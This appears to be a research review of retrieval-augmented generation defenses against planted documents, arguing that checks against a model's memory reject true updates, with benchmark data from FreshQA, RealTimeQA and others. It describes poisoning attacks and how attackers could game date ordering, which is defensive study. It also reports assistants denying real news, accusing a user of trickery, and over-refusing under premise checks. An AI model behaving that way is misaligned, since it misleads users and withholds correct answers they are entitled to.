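$$\min_{\mathcal{F}} \ \text{ASR} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{ACC} \ge \theta$$

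Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the filter, ASR is the attack success rate, and ACC is the accuracy. If the test questions contained no updates, a filter that rejected every true update could still meet this goal perfectly. Zhou and colleagues also test each defense with no planted documents, but they use the same fixed answers, so this test cannot reveal the error either.

The right value of $p$ for a deployed system is unknown and probably varies by question. In tests by Zou and colleagues, planted texts made up nearly all the retrieved results for targeted questions and almost never appeared for others. $p$ is therefore close to zero for most questions and close to one for a few, and the operator does not know which.

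A check is more useful if it runs only where something else suggests an attack, such as a cluster of near-identical texts, because $p$ is higher among those questions. The recommended configuration of TRIS works roughly this way. An attacker can exploit the same arithmetic by choosing questions whose answers change often, because a false report of a change is easiest to believe there.

### A news event

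A model has no memory of an event that happened after its training. It should therefore have no belief about the event, but it may treat the absence as evidence that the event did not happen.

On January 3, 2026, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Hours later, the magazine Wired asked the free default versions of several AI services why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. *ChatGPT zaprzeczał inwazji na Wenezuelę. Sztuczna inteligencja w chaosie* (2026), an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, describes the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 answered correctly, and Gemini cited 15 sources. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." In *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, the AI critic Marcus quotes ChatGPT's explanation that the confusion could come from "sensational headlines" and "social media misinformation".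 Perplexity answered that credible reporting did not support the question's premise.

Claude's training data ended in July 2025, so it did not cover the raid either, but Claude could search. ChatGPT and Perplexity seem to have issued their denials because they had no information about the raid and relied on outdated information that Maduro was in office.

The cause was probably a failure to search. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026), an article by Columbia's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, reports that ChatGPT answered the same question correctly on January 5, after searching the web. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center blames inconsistent decisions about when to search. If so, this is not an example of a prior check, because ChatGPT had no retrieved reports to reject.

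If a model answered TrustRAG's first prompt with the memory passage "The United States has not invaded Venezuela", it would be denying an event it had not learned about, and every true report that the retriever found would conflict with that passage.

Perplexity's explanation comes closer to a true change that looks like an attack. According to CJR, a spokesperson told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". The Tow Center interprets this to mean that something in the question's wording or context led the system to spend less computation on it, so the system may have answered from outdated data. It is unclear from the company's account what triggered the flag, but the account suggests that a filter built to catch abuse helped cause the system to deny true news.

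Evidence that assistants rejected documents they were shown is weaker. *La IA falla con Venezuela* (2026), an article in the Spanish regional newspaper Levante-EMV, reports that users on AI forums had shown ChatGPT news items and screenshots of the raid, and that it had called them fake or sensationalist. The newspaper does not name these users. It also reports that developers have set rules that make the models doubt sensitive political claims, but gives no source.

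In a better-documented case, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, tested Gemini 3 in November 2025, a day before Google released it, and tried to convince it that the year was 2025. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* reports that the model insisted it was still 2024 and accused him of trying to trick it, even after he showed it news articles, images and screenshots of Google searches. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* adds that the model had no internet connection at first and accepted the date once it could look up live information.

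Both accounts rely on Karpathy's own posts about a single conversation, so they don't show how often this happens. But the case closely matches the argument, because Gemini 3 mistook true documents for deception when they contradicted its outdated belief. It did so without an explicit check of documents against its own knowledge, which suggests that adding one could strengthen a tendency some models already have. Gemini 3 accepted the information when it came through its own search tool, so how a document arrives may matter as well as its content.

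### An officeholder

The correct answer to "Who is PayPal's chief executive?" changed twice in less than a month. Chriss held the job until the announcement on February 3, 2026. Jamie Miller, the finance and operations chief, then served as interim chief executive until Lores took over on March 1.

Suppose a user asks TrustRAG in August 2026 who runs PayPal, and the language model's training ended in mid-2025. The retriever returns PayPal's announcement, a copy of it from another website, and three older pages about Chriss. PayPal sent out its announcement through PR Newswire, whose releases other websites often reprint word for word, so the two copies would have nearly identical embeddings and wording. TrustRAG's first stage, clustering, treats that similarity as a sign of planted text. If K-means puts the two copies in a group of their own, both would exceed the similarity thresholds, and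 TrustRAG would remove the only passages with the correct answer before consulting the model's own knowledge.

Now suppose the retriever finds only one copy, so the announcement survives alongside four older pages. The model writes from memory that Alex Chriss is president and chief executive of PayPal. Chriss had held the job since late 2023, so the model has no reason to write "I don't know". At the consolidation step, five texts, including the model's own passage, name Chriss, and one names Lores. The model may also have learned that Lores heads HP, which would be a second contradiction with the announcement.

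If the model excludes the announcement, the external information and the memory passage in the final prompt both name Chriss, so the system gives an answer that is five months out of date. This example applies the published prompts to hypothetical passages, and the result could differ with another model or with more reports about Lores.

The same steps would protect the system from a forged announcement. An attacker could copy the layout of PayPal's release, give it a recent date and name a different executive. The model would write the same memory passage and find the same contradiction, so the check would exclude the forgery as well as the real release, without distinguishing between them.

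Systems with no prior check make this mistake too. Walters and colleagues gave Luna the date August 8, 2026 and asked whether the statement "Alex Chriss is the CEO of PayPal" was accurate. Luna ran one search of PayPal's website, with Chriss's name in the query, and received 18 results. It opened none of them, confirmed the statement and cited an outdated page from the site. Including Chriss's name probably made matters worse by favoring pages about the former CEO, which lowered $a$ in the formula. Luna rarely made such mistakes when it could search, judging 432 of 443 such statements correctly, but this example shows that a document from the official source can be wrong simply because it is old.

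### A price

Prices and other fast-moving figures are the extreme case. A model's remembered share price and its figure for a company's latest quarterly revenue are almost certainly out of date. With $c$ close to 1 and $a = 0.9$, a contradiction multiplies the odds that a document was planted by about 1.1. True and planted documents contradict the model's memory almost equally often, so a contradiction does very little to distinguish them.

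When a fact has changed since training, the document that agrees with the model's memory is the one to doubt. If a page gives the same share price that the model learned a year ago, the page is probably a year old. A check against the model's memory would favor that page over one with the current price, and the error grows as the model ages. Such pages are common in search results. Walters and colleagues examined search snippets for 50 finance facts, including quarterly revenues, and found at least one snippet with the current value for 45 of them and at least one with the old value for 22.

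Memory can still give a rough sense of scale. A model that remembers a share price of 60 dollars could reasonably doubt a page that gives 60,000. But the range of values it accepts has to be wide, and has to widen as its memory ages. Fortune reported in February 2026 that PayPal's share price had fallen by around 80% in five years, so a check that rejected any price below half of a five-year-old value would have rejected the true one. A wide range also lets attackers plant false figures that pass the check. Walters and colleagues counted a quarterly revenue figure as correct only if it came within 1% of the real one, so a planted figure that was 5% too high would be wrong, but it would look plausible to a model that knew the previous year's results.

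### A record

Records are the easiest case for a prior check because they normally move in only one direction. If the highest value a model remembers is $r$, a true new record $r'$ must satisfy $r' > r$. For records where lower is better, such as running times, the inequality is reversed. A document that claims a current record worse than the remembered one is therefore either outdated or false, and a check can reject it without discarding a true update.

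For example, Levante-EMV reported in a January 2026 headline that Valencia Basket had become the first team in the top Spanish basketball league to score 79 points in one half. A model that learned this figure could reject a later document that gave the record as 75, but not one that gave it as 82, which might be a new record or made up.

Other facts can also change in only one direction. The number of seasons of a running television series can rise but not fall, so a model that learned there were four should accept that there may now be five and reject three. A person who was alive according to the training data may have died since, but a credible report that a long-dead person is alive is almost impossible. Walters and colleagues included 43 deaths among their facts.

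The bound can be added to the calculation. If a share $b$ of planted claims falls on the impossible side, the check removes those at no cost, and among the documents that remain,

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{contradiction}) = \frac{(1-p)\,c\,a}{(1-p)\,c\,a + p(1-b)}$$

$b$ may be large against careless attackers, but an attacker who understands the rule can reduce it to zero by claiming that someone has broken the record. The bound also assumes that the document and the memory refer to the same record. An indoor record may be lower than an outdoor one, and a league record lower than a world record, so a model that confuses them would reject a correct document. Sports bodies also occasionally annul records, for instance after a failed drug test, and the rule would then reject the true value.

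## How FreshQA, RealTimeQA and later tests measure up-to-date answers

Researchers test whether a system keeps up with change by asking it questions whose answers have changed recently and grading it against the current answers. The two best-known sets of such questions are FreshQA and RealTimeQA. FreshQA has a fixed list of questions, and its maintainers revise the answers as the world changes. RealTimeQA took new questions from news quizzes every week.

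### FreshQA

Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023), in *FreshLLMs*, introduced FreshQA, a set of 600 questions. They wrote the questions with other language-processing researchers and online freelancers paid two dollars per question. The writers aimed for questions that people might plausibly type into a search engine, and for each one they gave the year the answer last changed and a link to a page supporting the answer. Vu and colleagues left out questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week, such as those about share prices.

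The questions fall into four classes:

- Never-changing questions have answers that almost never change, such as the breed of dog that Queen Elizabeth II was famous for keeping.
- Slow-changing questions have answers that typically change over several years, such as the number of vehicle models that Tesla offers.
- Fast-changing questions have answers that typically change within a year, such as Brad Pitt's most recent film.
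- False-premise questions contain a mistake that the system has to point out. One asks in which round Novak Djokovic lost at the 2022 Australian Open, where he was not allowed to play.

Vu and colleagues used 100 questions for development and the other 500, about 125 per class, for testing. A question's class can change. For example, "How long has Elon Musk been married to his current spouse?" had a false premise in 2023, but it would become a fast-changing question if he married again.

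FreshQA uses two grading modes. Relaxed grading checks only the main answer, while strict grading also requires every other claim in the response to be true and current. Both require a definite answer, so a model gets no credit for replying that it cannot provide real-time information. If a model warns that its answer may be out of date, strict grading accepts the answer only when the fact has evidently not changed.

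The authors made more than 50,000 of these judgments themselves. When two of them independently graded the same 100 answers, they agreed on 99% under relaxed grading and 96% under strict grading. They also wrote a prompt for grading answers with a language model, which agreed with the human graders about 96% of the time.

FreshLLMs, the paper that introduced FreshQA, tested models with 770 million to 540 billion parameters on April 26, 2023, without search. Overall accuracy ranged from 0.8% to 32.0% under strict grading and from 0.8% to 46.4% under relaxed grading. GPT-4 generally did best on fast-changing questions, but it never got more than 15% right. Larger models were not reliably better on these questions, since a larger model trained on the same old text still lacks the new answer.

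### FreshPrompt and the effect of search

Vu and colleagues also proposed FreshPrompt, a way of putting search results into a prompt. It sends the question to Google unchanged and collects the ordinary results, the answer box, and related questions that other users asked. Each item becomes a short entry with its source, date, title and text. FreshPrompt keeps the five newest entries for GPT-3.5 or the ten newest for GPT-4, and lists them from oldest to newest so that the newest is closest to the question. The prompt opens with five worked examples that show how to reason through such entries to the most relevant and up-to-date answer.

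These were the strict scores in April 2023, in percent:

| System | All questions | Fast-changing | Slow-changing | Never-changing | False-premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no search | 26.0 | 4.0 | 15.2 | 58.7 | 25.8 |
| GPT-4, no search | 28.6 | 12.0 | 4.0 | 64.3 | 33.9 |
| Google's answer box or top result | 39.6 | 32.0 | 46.4 | 68.3 | 11.3 |
| Perplexity | 52.2 | 38.4 | 53.6 | 79.4 | 37.1 |
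| GPT-3.5 with FreshPrompt | 56.0 | 46.4 | 60.8 | 80.2 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 with FreshPrompt | 75.6 | 59.2 | 77.6 | 94.4 | 71.0 |

Search raised GPT-4's accuracy on fast-changing questions from 12.0% to 59.2%, but this gain overstates how often search replaced an outdated answer. Without search, GPT-4 declined to answer 60% of these questions and got 12% right, so it answered at most 28% wrongly. Even if search corrected all of those, at least 19 of the 47 points came from questions GPT-4 had declined, where the documents had no existing answer to displace.

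The number of entries mattered more than their order. GPT-4 scored 61.4% overall with one entry and 77.6% with 15. In a version that showed only the text of each entry, ordering them by date rather than randomly added about two points.

Newer models do much better without search than older ones did. In *Decoupling Search from Reasoning*, a study for the delivery company DoorDash, Aboah Boateng, MacDonald and colleagues (2026) tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on FreshQA, with GPT-4.1 as a relaxed grader. The models averaged 56.4% without search and 72.6% with their developers' search tools. Search raised GPT-4o's score by 14 points, from 60.0% to 74.0%, while FreshPrompt had raised GPT-4's by 31 points in 2023, also under relaxed grading. The comparison is rough because the graders and the answers had changed in between.

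*LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) tested models from late 2025 on FreshQA's 600 questions without internet access. Gemini 3 Pro answered 74.3% correctly and GPT-5.2 answered 72.2%, about the same as GPT-4 with search in 2023. Both newer models answered about 47% of the fast-changing questions correctly.

A model can get some answers right without knowing the latest news, because some answers recur. Vu and colleagues point out that *Succession* had won the most recent Emmy for best drama when they wrote, but it had also won in 2020, so a model trained in 2021 could be right by chance. Other answers change slowly or predictably enough for a model to guess them. The maintainers still revise FreshQA, and *Search From the Start* (2026) used a version dated April 21, 2026. In that paper's test, a small model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained to use search, correctly answered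 43% of the never-changing questions, 22% of the slow-changing ones and 9% of the fast-changing ones.

Search can also make answers worse. On the hard portion of SealQA, a later test set with a similar design, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini rose from 3.1% to 10.9% on fast-changing questions when it used FreshPrompt, but fell from 20.3% to 12.7% on never-changing ones (*SealQA*, 2025). This gives some support for consulting the model's memory on stable facts, but not on facts that change.

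### The cost of rejecting false premises

FreshQA rewards a system for keeping up with the news and for rejecting false premises in questions, and these aims can conflict. Vu and colleagues tested this by adding one sentence to FreshPrompt: "Please check if the question contains a valid premise before answering."

With GPT-3.5, the sentence raised the strict score on false-premise questions from 36.3% to 59.7%. On questions with valid premises it cut the score from 62.5% to 27.1%. Every class suffered, but the fast-changing questions suffered most in proportion:

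| GPT-3.5 with FreshPrompt | Without the premise check | With it | Share of correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never-changing | 80.2% | 38.9% | 49% |
| Slow-changing | 60.8% | 28.0% | 46% |
| Fast-changing | 46.4% | 14.4% | 31% |

GPT-4 lost much less accuracy on questions without false premises. Its strict score fell from 77.1% to 74.2% on those questions and rose from 71.0% to 77.4% on false-premise ones. A more capable model seems to apply the instruction more selectively, so the GPT-3.5 result is a poor guide to current systems. The loss is easy to miss in overall scores. Under relaxed grading, GPT-4's overall score rose by 1.2 points with the check, but its false-premise score rose by 11.3 points, so its accuracy on the remaining three quarters of the questions must have dropped by about two points.

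A premise check resembles a prior check, except that the suspect claim comes from the user's question instead of a document. When Wired asked about the raid on Venezuela, Perplexity responded that credible reporting did not support the premise. FreshQA rewards that answer for a false-premise question, but here it was wrong because the premise was true and new. The fast-changing questions that Vu and colleagues print as examples, such as "What is Brad Pitt's most recent movie as an actor", do not assert the new fact, so a system that rejected every surprising claim in a question could do well on them. To measure this error, a test would need pairs of questions, one that assumes a real recent event and one that assumes an invented event of the same kind.

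### RealTimeQA

Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *RealTime QA*, avoided having to revise answers by collecting new questions. Every Saturday they took about 30 multiple-choice questions from the weekly news quizzes of CNN, USA Today and The Week. They searched those three outlets' articles for each question and shared up to ten results. Other researchers could use these articles or find their own, and had until the next set appeared to submit answers. The results cover 1,470 questions from June 17, 2022 to June 2, 2023.

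Most of the questions are easy for a person with a search engine. The researchers answered 300 of them using Google and got 96.7% right. About one in ten does not depend on recent news. For example, the retirement of Internet Explorer prompted a question about the year the browser first appeared.

Kasai and colleagues ran six baseline systems each week. Two answered from memory. The other four each received five documents, either from a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia or from the news search, and passed them to GPT-3 or to a smaller model based on BART. The GPT-3 prompt included each article's title, date and first two paragraphs.

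| Documents | Answering model | Correct, choosing from the options | Exactly correct, without options |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | T5 | 39.1% | 9.7% |
| None | GPT-3 | 44.9% | 15.3% |
| Wikipedia, 2018 | BART | 27.4% | 2.4% |
| Wikipedia, 2018 | GPT-3 | 43.9% | 13.3% |
| News search | BART | 46.9% | 17.5% |
| News search | GPT-3 | 66.5% | 34.6% |

GPT-3 scored slightly lower with an old copy of Wikipedia than from memory alone. Current articles more than doubled its score when it had to write the answer itself.

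In several published examples, GPT-3 replaced the answer it gave from memory when the articles gave a different one. Asked which national park had closed after historic rainfall, it said Yosemite from memory and Yellowstone after reading the news. Asked which age group had just begun to receive Covid-19 vaccines in the United States, it changed its answer from "18 and up" to "Children under 5", although four of the five articles dated from 2021 and only one reported the new program.

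When the search failed to find a relevant article, GPT-3 still gave an answer, often an outdated one. In July 2022 a question asked which head of state had announced his resignation that week. The expected answer was Boris Johnson, though he was the head of government. The retrieved articles included two from August 2021 about the resignation of Andrew Cuomo, the governor of New York, and GPT-3 answered "Andrew Cuomo". Another question asked which country's government had just called it bankrupt. The answer was Sri Lanka, but GPT-3 said Venezuela, which does not appear in the article extracts that Kasai and colleagues print. GPT-3 probably supplied that name from memory, so a check against memory could not have caught the error. Such a check might have caught the Cuomo error, so the two need different remedies.

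Kasai and colleagues manually classified the answers that the best system gave without multiple-choice options in the first six weeks. They found that 52% were correct, 34% were wrong because of the search, and 13% were wrong because GPT-3 misread the articles. GPT-3 usually followed a relevant article when it had one. When it had none, it often failed to say so, which caused much of the remaining error.

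In the same six weeks, GPT-3 with news search chose the right option 69.3% of the time when the prompt dated both the question and the articles, slightly more than the 65.9% when it dated neither. Without articles, dating the question lowered GPT-3's score from 45.8% to 39.7%. Kasai and colleagues suggest this may be because the model had rarely seen such dates in training. TrustRAG's and Astute RAG's prompts don't include the date of the question or the articles by default.

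Most RealTimeQA questions are about events, so they test a different condition from the PayPal example. A model trained before June 2022 had no stored answer about the Yellowstone flood and could only guess, but it had a firm answer about who ran a company or a country. RealTimeQA does not separate these two kinds of question, so the fact that GPT-3 dropped its Yosemite guess is weak evidence of how it would treat a confident but outdated answer.

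### Tests that start from a recorded change

Several later test sets use facts whose old and new values are both recorded. *EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) takes facts about countries, companies, athletes and organizations from Wikidata, a public database, and updates them to December 31, 2024. Each fact has a list of values and the period in which each was correct, so the test can pair a question about who held a post on a particular day with a document that is accurate for a different day.

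One test pairs a question about the past with a document that is too new for it. The question might ask who was president of the United States on July 11, 2007, while the document reports Donald Trump's election in 2024. GPT-4o got 72.0% of such questions right without a document and 57.3% with one, and Microsoft's Phi-4 fell from 47.8% to 10.0%. The other test pairs a question about the present with an outdated document, which lowered GPT-4o's score from 70.5% to 61.8%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that models detect an outdated document more readily than one written after the period in question. Removing dates from the documents raised the rate at which GPT-4o repeated the too-new document's answer from 14.6% to 39.6%.

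Both tests reward a model for setting the document aside, so a model could do well on them by trusting its memory over every document. Neither test includes questions about the present where the document is current and the model's memory is outdated, which is the case where checking documents against the model's own knowledge does harm.

EvolveBench shows that models remember some subjects much better than others. Without documents, the models averaged about 80% on heads of state, 56% on companies, 43% on athletes and 26% on organizations. Part of the shortfall arises because a model trained before late 2024 could not know the latest values, but many of the questions concern earlier periods. Zhu and colleagues suggest that public sources record changes of company personnel and sports transfers less fully than changes of government. A defense that checks reports against the model's memory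 therefore relies on a much weaker record for company officers than for presidents.

*DynaQuest* (Lin, Li and Ng, 2025) comes closer to measuring true updates because each question is based on a documented change. It compares successive versions of Wikipedia pages and generates questions from changes in the infoboxes (the summary panels beside an article). Repeating the comparison yields newer questions. Lin, Li and Ng also train models with reinforcement learning to use the supplied context for questions that depend on time.

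*LiveSearchBench* (2025) similarly compares versions of Wikidata. It combines facts that are new to the database with facts whose value has changed. Anyone evaluating prior checks would want to separate the two groups, because the model may have learned an old value only for facts in the second. *AntiLeakBench* (2024) pairs each changed fact with a supporting document. For Lionel Messi's move to Inter Miami, it looks for a Wikipedia article revision made after the move and keeps it if the article's summary names both the player and the club. If the revision also postdates the model's cutoff, the pair contains a true update and a genuine report of it. *HoH* (2025) uses monthly Wikipedia copies to study how outdated documents affect a RAG system.

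### Answer keys that go out of date

Most defense evaluations use older question sets whose answers nobody revises. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, measured how far five such sets had fallen behind by July 2025. They used a language model to pick out time-sensitive questions, those with a factual answer that can change. A program then searched Wikipedia and the web for the current answer to each. Their drift score is the share of time-sensitive questions whose official answer $y_i$ differs from the current one $y_i^*$:

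$$\text{drift} = \frac{1}{|D_{ts}|}\sum_{i=1}^{|D_{ts}|} \mathbb{I}\,[\,y_i \neq y_i^*\,]$$

where $D_{ts}$ is the set of time-sensitive questions. The last column below multiplies the drift score by the share of questions that are time-sensitive.

| Question set | Released | Time-sensitive share | Outdated share of those | Outdated share of the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% |
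| BoolQ | 2019 | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% |

The last column is the relevant one for a score on the whole set, and its values are small. For Natural Questions, which both Zou and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues used to test planted documents, the value is about one question in forty. Human reviewers judged about 90% of a sample of 105 answers the search program retrieved to be accurate, so some apparent drift may be search error.

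These few questions still push scores in the wrong direction, because their outdated answers reward the error that a prior check is most likely to make. SelfAware's official answer for the most populous country is China, so a system whose prior check discards a current page and answers China from old memory gets the point, while a system that uses the page and answers India does not.

Jiang and colleagues estimate how often current answers receive this penalty. Their highest figure is 24.1% of the time-sensitive questions, for GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions. That number is hard to believe, because it would mean that GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer to almost every question with an outdated key. Yet it gave the current answer to only 37.0% of all the time-sensitive questions, so it would have succeeded on only about 17% of those whose key was still current. More likely, the language model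 that compared the answers was inconsistent about what counted as a match. Most of the other estimates are between 7% and 20%, and the same doubt applies to them.

A test's documents can go out of date along with its answer key. BoolQ supplies a passage with each question. Jiang and colleagues subtracted each model's agreement with the official answers from its agreement with the current ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, the difference was +2.7 points without the passages and −12.2 points with them, so the old passages shifted the model toward the old answers.

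### New to which model?

Whether a question is post-cutoff depends on the model. RealTimeQA's questions from June 2022 were new to GPT-3. Qian and colleagues traced GPT-5's knowledge of dated financial facts to the third quarter of 2024, more than a year after the last of the 1,470 questions. *RetrievalQA* (2024) used newer RealTimeQA items, from October 2023 to January 2024, to find questions that a model could not answer from memory, but GPT-5's training period covers those too.

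If an evaluator now ran a defense with GPT-5 on RealTimeQA's 2022 questions and articles, the articles would mostly report what the model had already learned. A check against the model's own knowledge would therefore reject few of them, and clean accuracy would stay high. This would show that the check accepts old news, but not how it handles articles that contradict the model, because the test would include few of them. RobustRAG also used RealTimeQA, and its results depend in the same way on which model answered the questions.

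Zhang and colleagues generate the questions in *LiveNewsBench* from recent news articles to keep them newer than the models' training data. They have committed to replacing the questions every quarter, and they test models on those from the latest two months. A person checked the 200 questions used for the scores below. The first three columns of results are for models without internet access, and the last is for models allowed up to five searches and five page visits per question.

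| Model | FreshQA, all | FreshQA, fast-changing | *LiveNewsBench*, no search | *LiveNewsBench*, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72.2% | 47.4% | 21.5% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.3% | 46.8% | 20.5% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 42.9% | 13.0% | 82.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 61.0% | 40.9% | 10.0% | 84.5% |

Some of the remaining correct answers without search are good guesses. When asked which US agency had struck a Venezuelan dock, many models correctly answered the CIA. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the agency's history of covert operations abroad.

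But in *LiveNewsBench*, Zhang and colleagues excluded questions whose answers may change later, because these would need constant revision, and left them to future work. The benchmark tests whether a system can find new information, so its scores cannot show whether a system keeps giving old values after the facts change. To test that, an evaluator must choose facts that changed after the training cutoff of every model in the comparison, as Walters and colleagues did with their 225, and confirm that each model still gives the old value.

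### High scores without planted documents

FreshQA and RealTimeQA contain no documents planted to deceive the system, though the search results may be irrelevant, old or mistaken. A high score shows that a system finds and uses current information. A system that always trusted its newest document would do well on both sets, but an attacker could control it with a single page.

FreshPrompt sorts search results by date, keeps the newest and puts them closest to the question. This is sensible when every date is accurate, but an attacker who got a false page with today's date into the results would secure the best position in the prompt. Date order added two points on FreshQA, but FreshQA cannot measure this risk. An evaluation could measure it by pairing the same questions with false reports of a change and recording both the attack success rate and the update acceptance rate, which is the share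 of true updates that the system's answer follows.

*Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) uses questions from FreshQA and two other sets to test how outdated and adversarial documents affect answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini answered 70.8% correctly when it received only documents that support the right answer. Adding outdated documents lowered this to 64.6%, and adding adversarial ones lowered it to 34.0% in the harder of two settings. Filtering the documents before answering raised accuracy in that harder setting to 43.1%, but lowered it from 64.6% to 62.5% when only outdated documents were added.

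## What models believe about changed facts and how they use corrections

A language model may already fail to use documents that contradict what it learned in training, even without a prior check. Measuring how many more true updates a check would block therefore requires knowing how many the model misses on its own. That number depends on what the model answers from memory after a fact has changed, and on how it responds to a document that gives the new value.

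### Answers about events after the cutoff

Pęzik and colleagues built LLMLagBench to find where a model's knowledge ends. From news reports of 2021 to 2025, they selected 1,713 questions, about seven per week, that nobody could have answered reliably before the news broke. One question is who died in a shooting outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024. They prompt the model to write "I don't know" rather than speculate. A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 2 by how well it matches the reference answer, and a statistical procedure finds the dates at which the scores drop.

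After the last drop, models differed widely in how often they declined to answer:

| Model | Last drop in scores | Declined after it | Mean score after it (0 to 2) | Answered wrongly after it, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | December 2024 | 95.1% | 0.05 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | May 2024 | 46.1% | 0.13 | 41% |
| gpt-oss-120b | September 2023 | 32.2% | 0.19 | 49% |
| Gemma 3 4B | January 2024 | 12.6% | 0.14 | 73% |

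The last column follows from the two before it. Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, had a mean score of 0.14. Answers that were at least partly right scored 1 or more, so at most 14% of its answers were partly right. It declined 12.6% of the questions, so it gave wrong answers to at least 73%.

If a prior check asked about a recent event, Gemma 3 4B would therefore usually invent a memory passage, and Claude Sonnet 4 would nearly always answer "I don't know." Some of Claude Sonnet 4's "I don't know" answers come from caution rather than ignorance, since it also declined 28.7% of the questions about events before February 2023, well inside its training period.

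Most of these questions concern new events, so a model has no old answer to give. Pęzik and colleagues also describe one case where a model had an old answer. They asked Llama 3.1 70B, whose knowledge cutoff their test placed in October 2023, whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood need intervention. The EU had made 15 its limit in February 2024, but the model relied on older, less protective US thresholds and expressed no doubt.

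Explicitly allowing models to say they can't verify a claim also makes them look more careful than they are in ordinary use. Walters and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna without search and found that its endorsement of false claims was 17.5 points lower when it had to include an answer line, which in most prompts could be "cannot verify", than when it answered in free prose.

### Models that know both the old and the new value

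A model can also have learned the new value and still give the old one. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, call this parametric temporal conflict. Take a question $q$, an old answer, a new answer, and a phrase $c$ that sets the date. The model is in conflict if

$$P(a_{\text{old}} \mid q) > P(a_{\text{new}} \mid q) \quad \text{and} \quad P(a_{\text{new}} \mid q, c) \gg P(a_{\text{old}} \mid q, c)$$

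so that it prefers the old answer by default and the new one once the question includes a date.

Hossain and colleagues took from Wikidata 8,746 handovers between 2010 and 2024 among heads of state, heads of government, company chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. They used two prompts for each handover. The plain prompt asks who holds the office, and the dated prompt asks who held it at a time when the successor was in post. They tested four base models, which have not been further trained to act as assistants, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the names of the outgoing officeholder and the successor, rather than relying on the text it generated.

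All four models gave the old holder the higher probability in 53% to 54% of the handovers, but few of these were conflicts in the strict sense. Hossain and colleagues first excluded the handovers where the new name stayed improbable even with a date in the question, which left 28% to 66% of them, depending on the model. Of those, 4.1% to 10.3% were strict conflicts. For Llama 3.1 8B, that was 596 handovers, about one in eight of those where it ranked the old holder higher. In the rest, either the new name stayed too improbable or the model did not switch to it when the question gave a date.

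They then tried two simple ways to get the model to give the new name in the conflict cases. One puts a date before the question ("In 2021: ..."), and the other tells the model to "Answer with the current, most up-to-date fact".

| Model | Conflict cases | New name preferred with a date prefix | New name preferred with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 101 | 61% | 42% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 248 | 78% | 28% |
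| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 481 | 79% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 596 | 81% | 19% |

The date prefix succeeds partly by construction, because the definition selects cases where a dated question changes the model's preference. The gap between the two columns is more informative. It may exist because texts from every year describe that year's officeholder as current, so the word "current" doesn't help the model identify which of two officeholders came later.

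The date in the prefix also came from someone who knew when the successor took over. A deployed system has only today's date, which may be years after its training data ends, and the prefix may work less well with such a date. In these cases, the undated memory prompts in TrustRAG and Astute RAG would tend to produce the old name.

Hossain and colleagues trained a detector on the models' internal states to find the conflicts automatically, but it scored only between 0.47 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A list of risky facts for one model would not carry over to another, because only six of the 1,287 handovers that put at least one model in conflict did so in all four. Conflicts were most common for heads of state and, in the three larger models, for changes in 2020 and 2021. When the models wrote freely, they often drifted into definitions, and no method consistently produced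 the new name, so the percentages measure a preference between two candidate answers, not what a user would see.

### Corrections that models find by searching

A model needs a document to know about a fact that changed after its training cutoff. Walters and colleagues (October 2026) ran the test closest to this situation, using 225 changed facts: 62 clauses in US drug labels, 52 company finance facts, 47 transfers of athletes, 43 deaths, 13 changes of senior company officer and 8 reclassifications of chemicals as carcinogens.

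Walters and colleagues first tested Luna with OpenAI's own web search. They then gave Luna and six configurations of open-weight models the same saved results from Brave Search. For each of 223 facts, every model saw ten results with titles, addresses and snippets, and could open the pages and search within them. For 62 facts, the page with the correct value was not in the top ten, so they inserted it without marking it.

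Some prompts were open questions, such as which club a player plays for. Others contained a claim with either the old or the new value, and the model had to judge whether the claim was accurate. The accuracy figures exclude cases where a model declined to answer.

| Model | Open questions, with search | Claim checks, no search | Claim checks, with search | Answered without opening a page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
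| Luna, OpenAI's own search | 93.5% | 55.7% | 97.5% | 53.6% |
| Luna | 91.8% | 54.6% | 89.6% | 9.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 94.4% | 53.6% | 93.8% | 13.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 51.0% | 93.1% | 2.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 95.4% | 52.1% | 92.4% | 7.9% |
| gemma-4-31b | 92.0% | 45.7% | 77.2% | 64.6% |
| gemma-4-31b with reasoning | 89.6% | 47.6% | 77.5% | 56.5% |
| qwen3-8b | 85.8% | 58.4% | 85.4% | 76.0% |

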